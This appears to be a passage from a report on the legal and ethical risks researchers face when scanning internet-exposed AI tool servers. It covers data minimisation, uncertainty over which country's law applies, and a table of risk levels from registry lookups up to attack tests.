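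Researchers can reduce both legal and ethical risk by storing only the fields they need and replacing server names with salted hashes. The hashed data is still personal, though, as long as the researcher keeps the means to reverse the hashing. A tool call that returns customer records is much harder to justify, because the researcher can't limit what comes back. A successful test can also create work for the operator. One operator told Hantke and colleagues that noticing a leak of user data would mean having to go to the data protection authority.

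### When the server's country is unknown

A researcher often can't tell which of these laws applies. Many tool servers run on cloud platforms or behind delivery networks. A delivery network passes traffic through machines close to the visitor, so the IP address shows the location of one of those machines, and the tool server may be in another country. A cloud platform can also move a server without notice. The operator may live in one country and store data in a second, while the researcher works in a third, and each country could claim authority over the scan.

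Censys' April 2026 survey found tool servers in 56 countries. A legal exemption in the researcher's own country would not bind prosecutors in the other 55. The experts in the German study thought only an international agreement could solve this problem, and no such agreement exists for security research.

Researchers can design the whole study for the strictest law likely to apply, which in practice means stopping at the tool listing unless the operator consents. Alternatively, they can exclude servers in countries where the legal risk is high, but this depends on location data that may be wrong, and it biases the results if servers in those countries differ from the rest. Researchers who do this should publish the list of excluded countries and limit any percentages to the remaining ones.

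The researcher's home country usually matters most in practice, because its police can seize equipment and its courts can enforce a judgment. But researchers travel, and their universities and employers may have offices in other countries.

| Rung | Main legal risk | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Registries and code | Breaking a registry's terms, or storing developers' personal data | How far the terms bind a visitor without an account |
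| 1. Scan database | Breaking the database company's contract, or storing personal data | Whether a researcher who requests a new scan is legally the one who accesses the server |
| 2. Handshake | Unauthorized access in the United Kingdom, and a civil claim anywhere if the server fails | Whether a server exposed by accident gives strangers permission to connect |
| 3. Tool listing | The same, plus collecting personal or confidential data | Whether tool names that suggest private use, or a random path, count as a barrier |
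| 4. Tool call | Unauthorized access to the system behind the server, altering data, and liability for side effects | Whether an open tool gives permission to use the operator's stored credential |
| 5. Attack test | Prosecution for bypassing a barrier, altering data or disrupting a system, and civil damages | Whether a test that only causes a delay is an offense, and which tests count as good-faith research |
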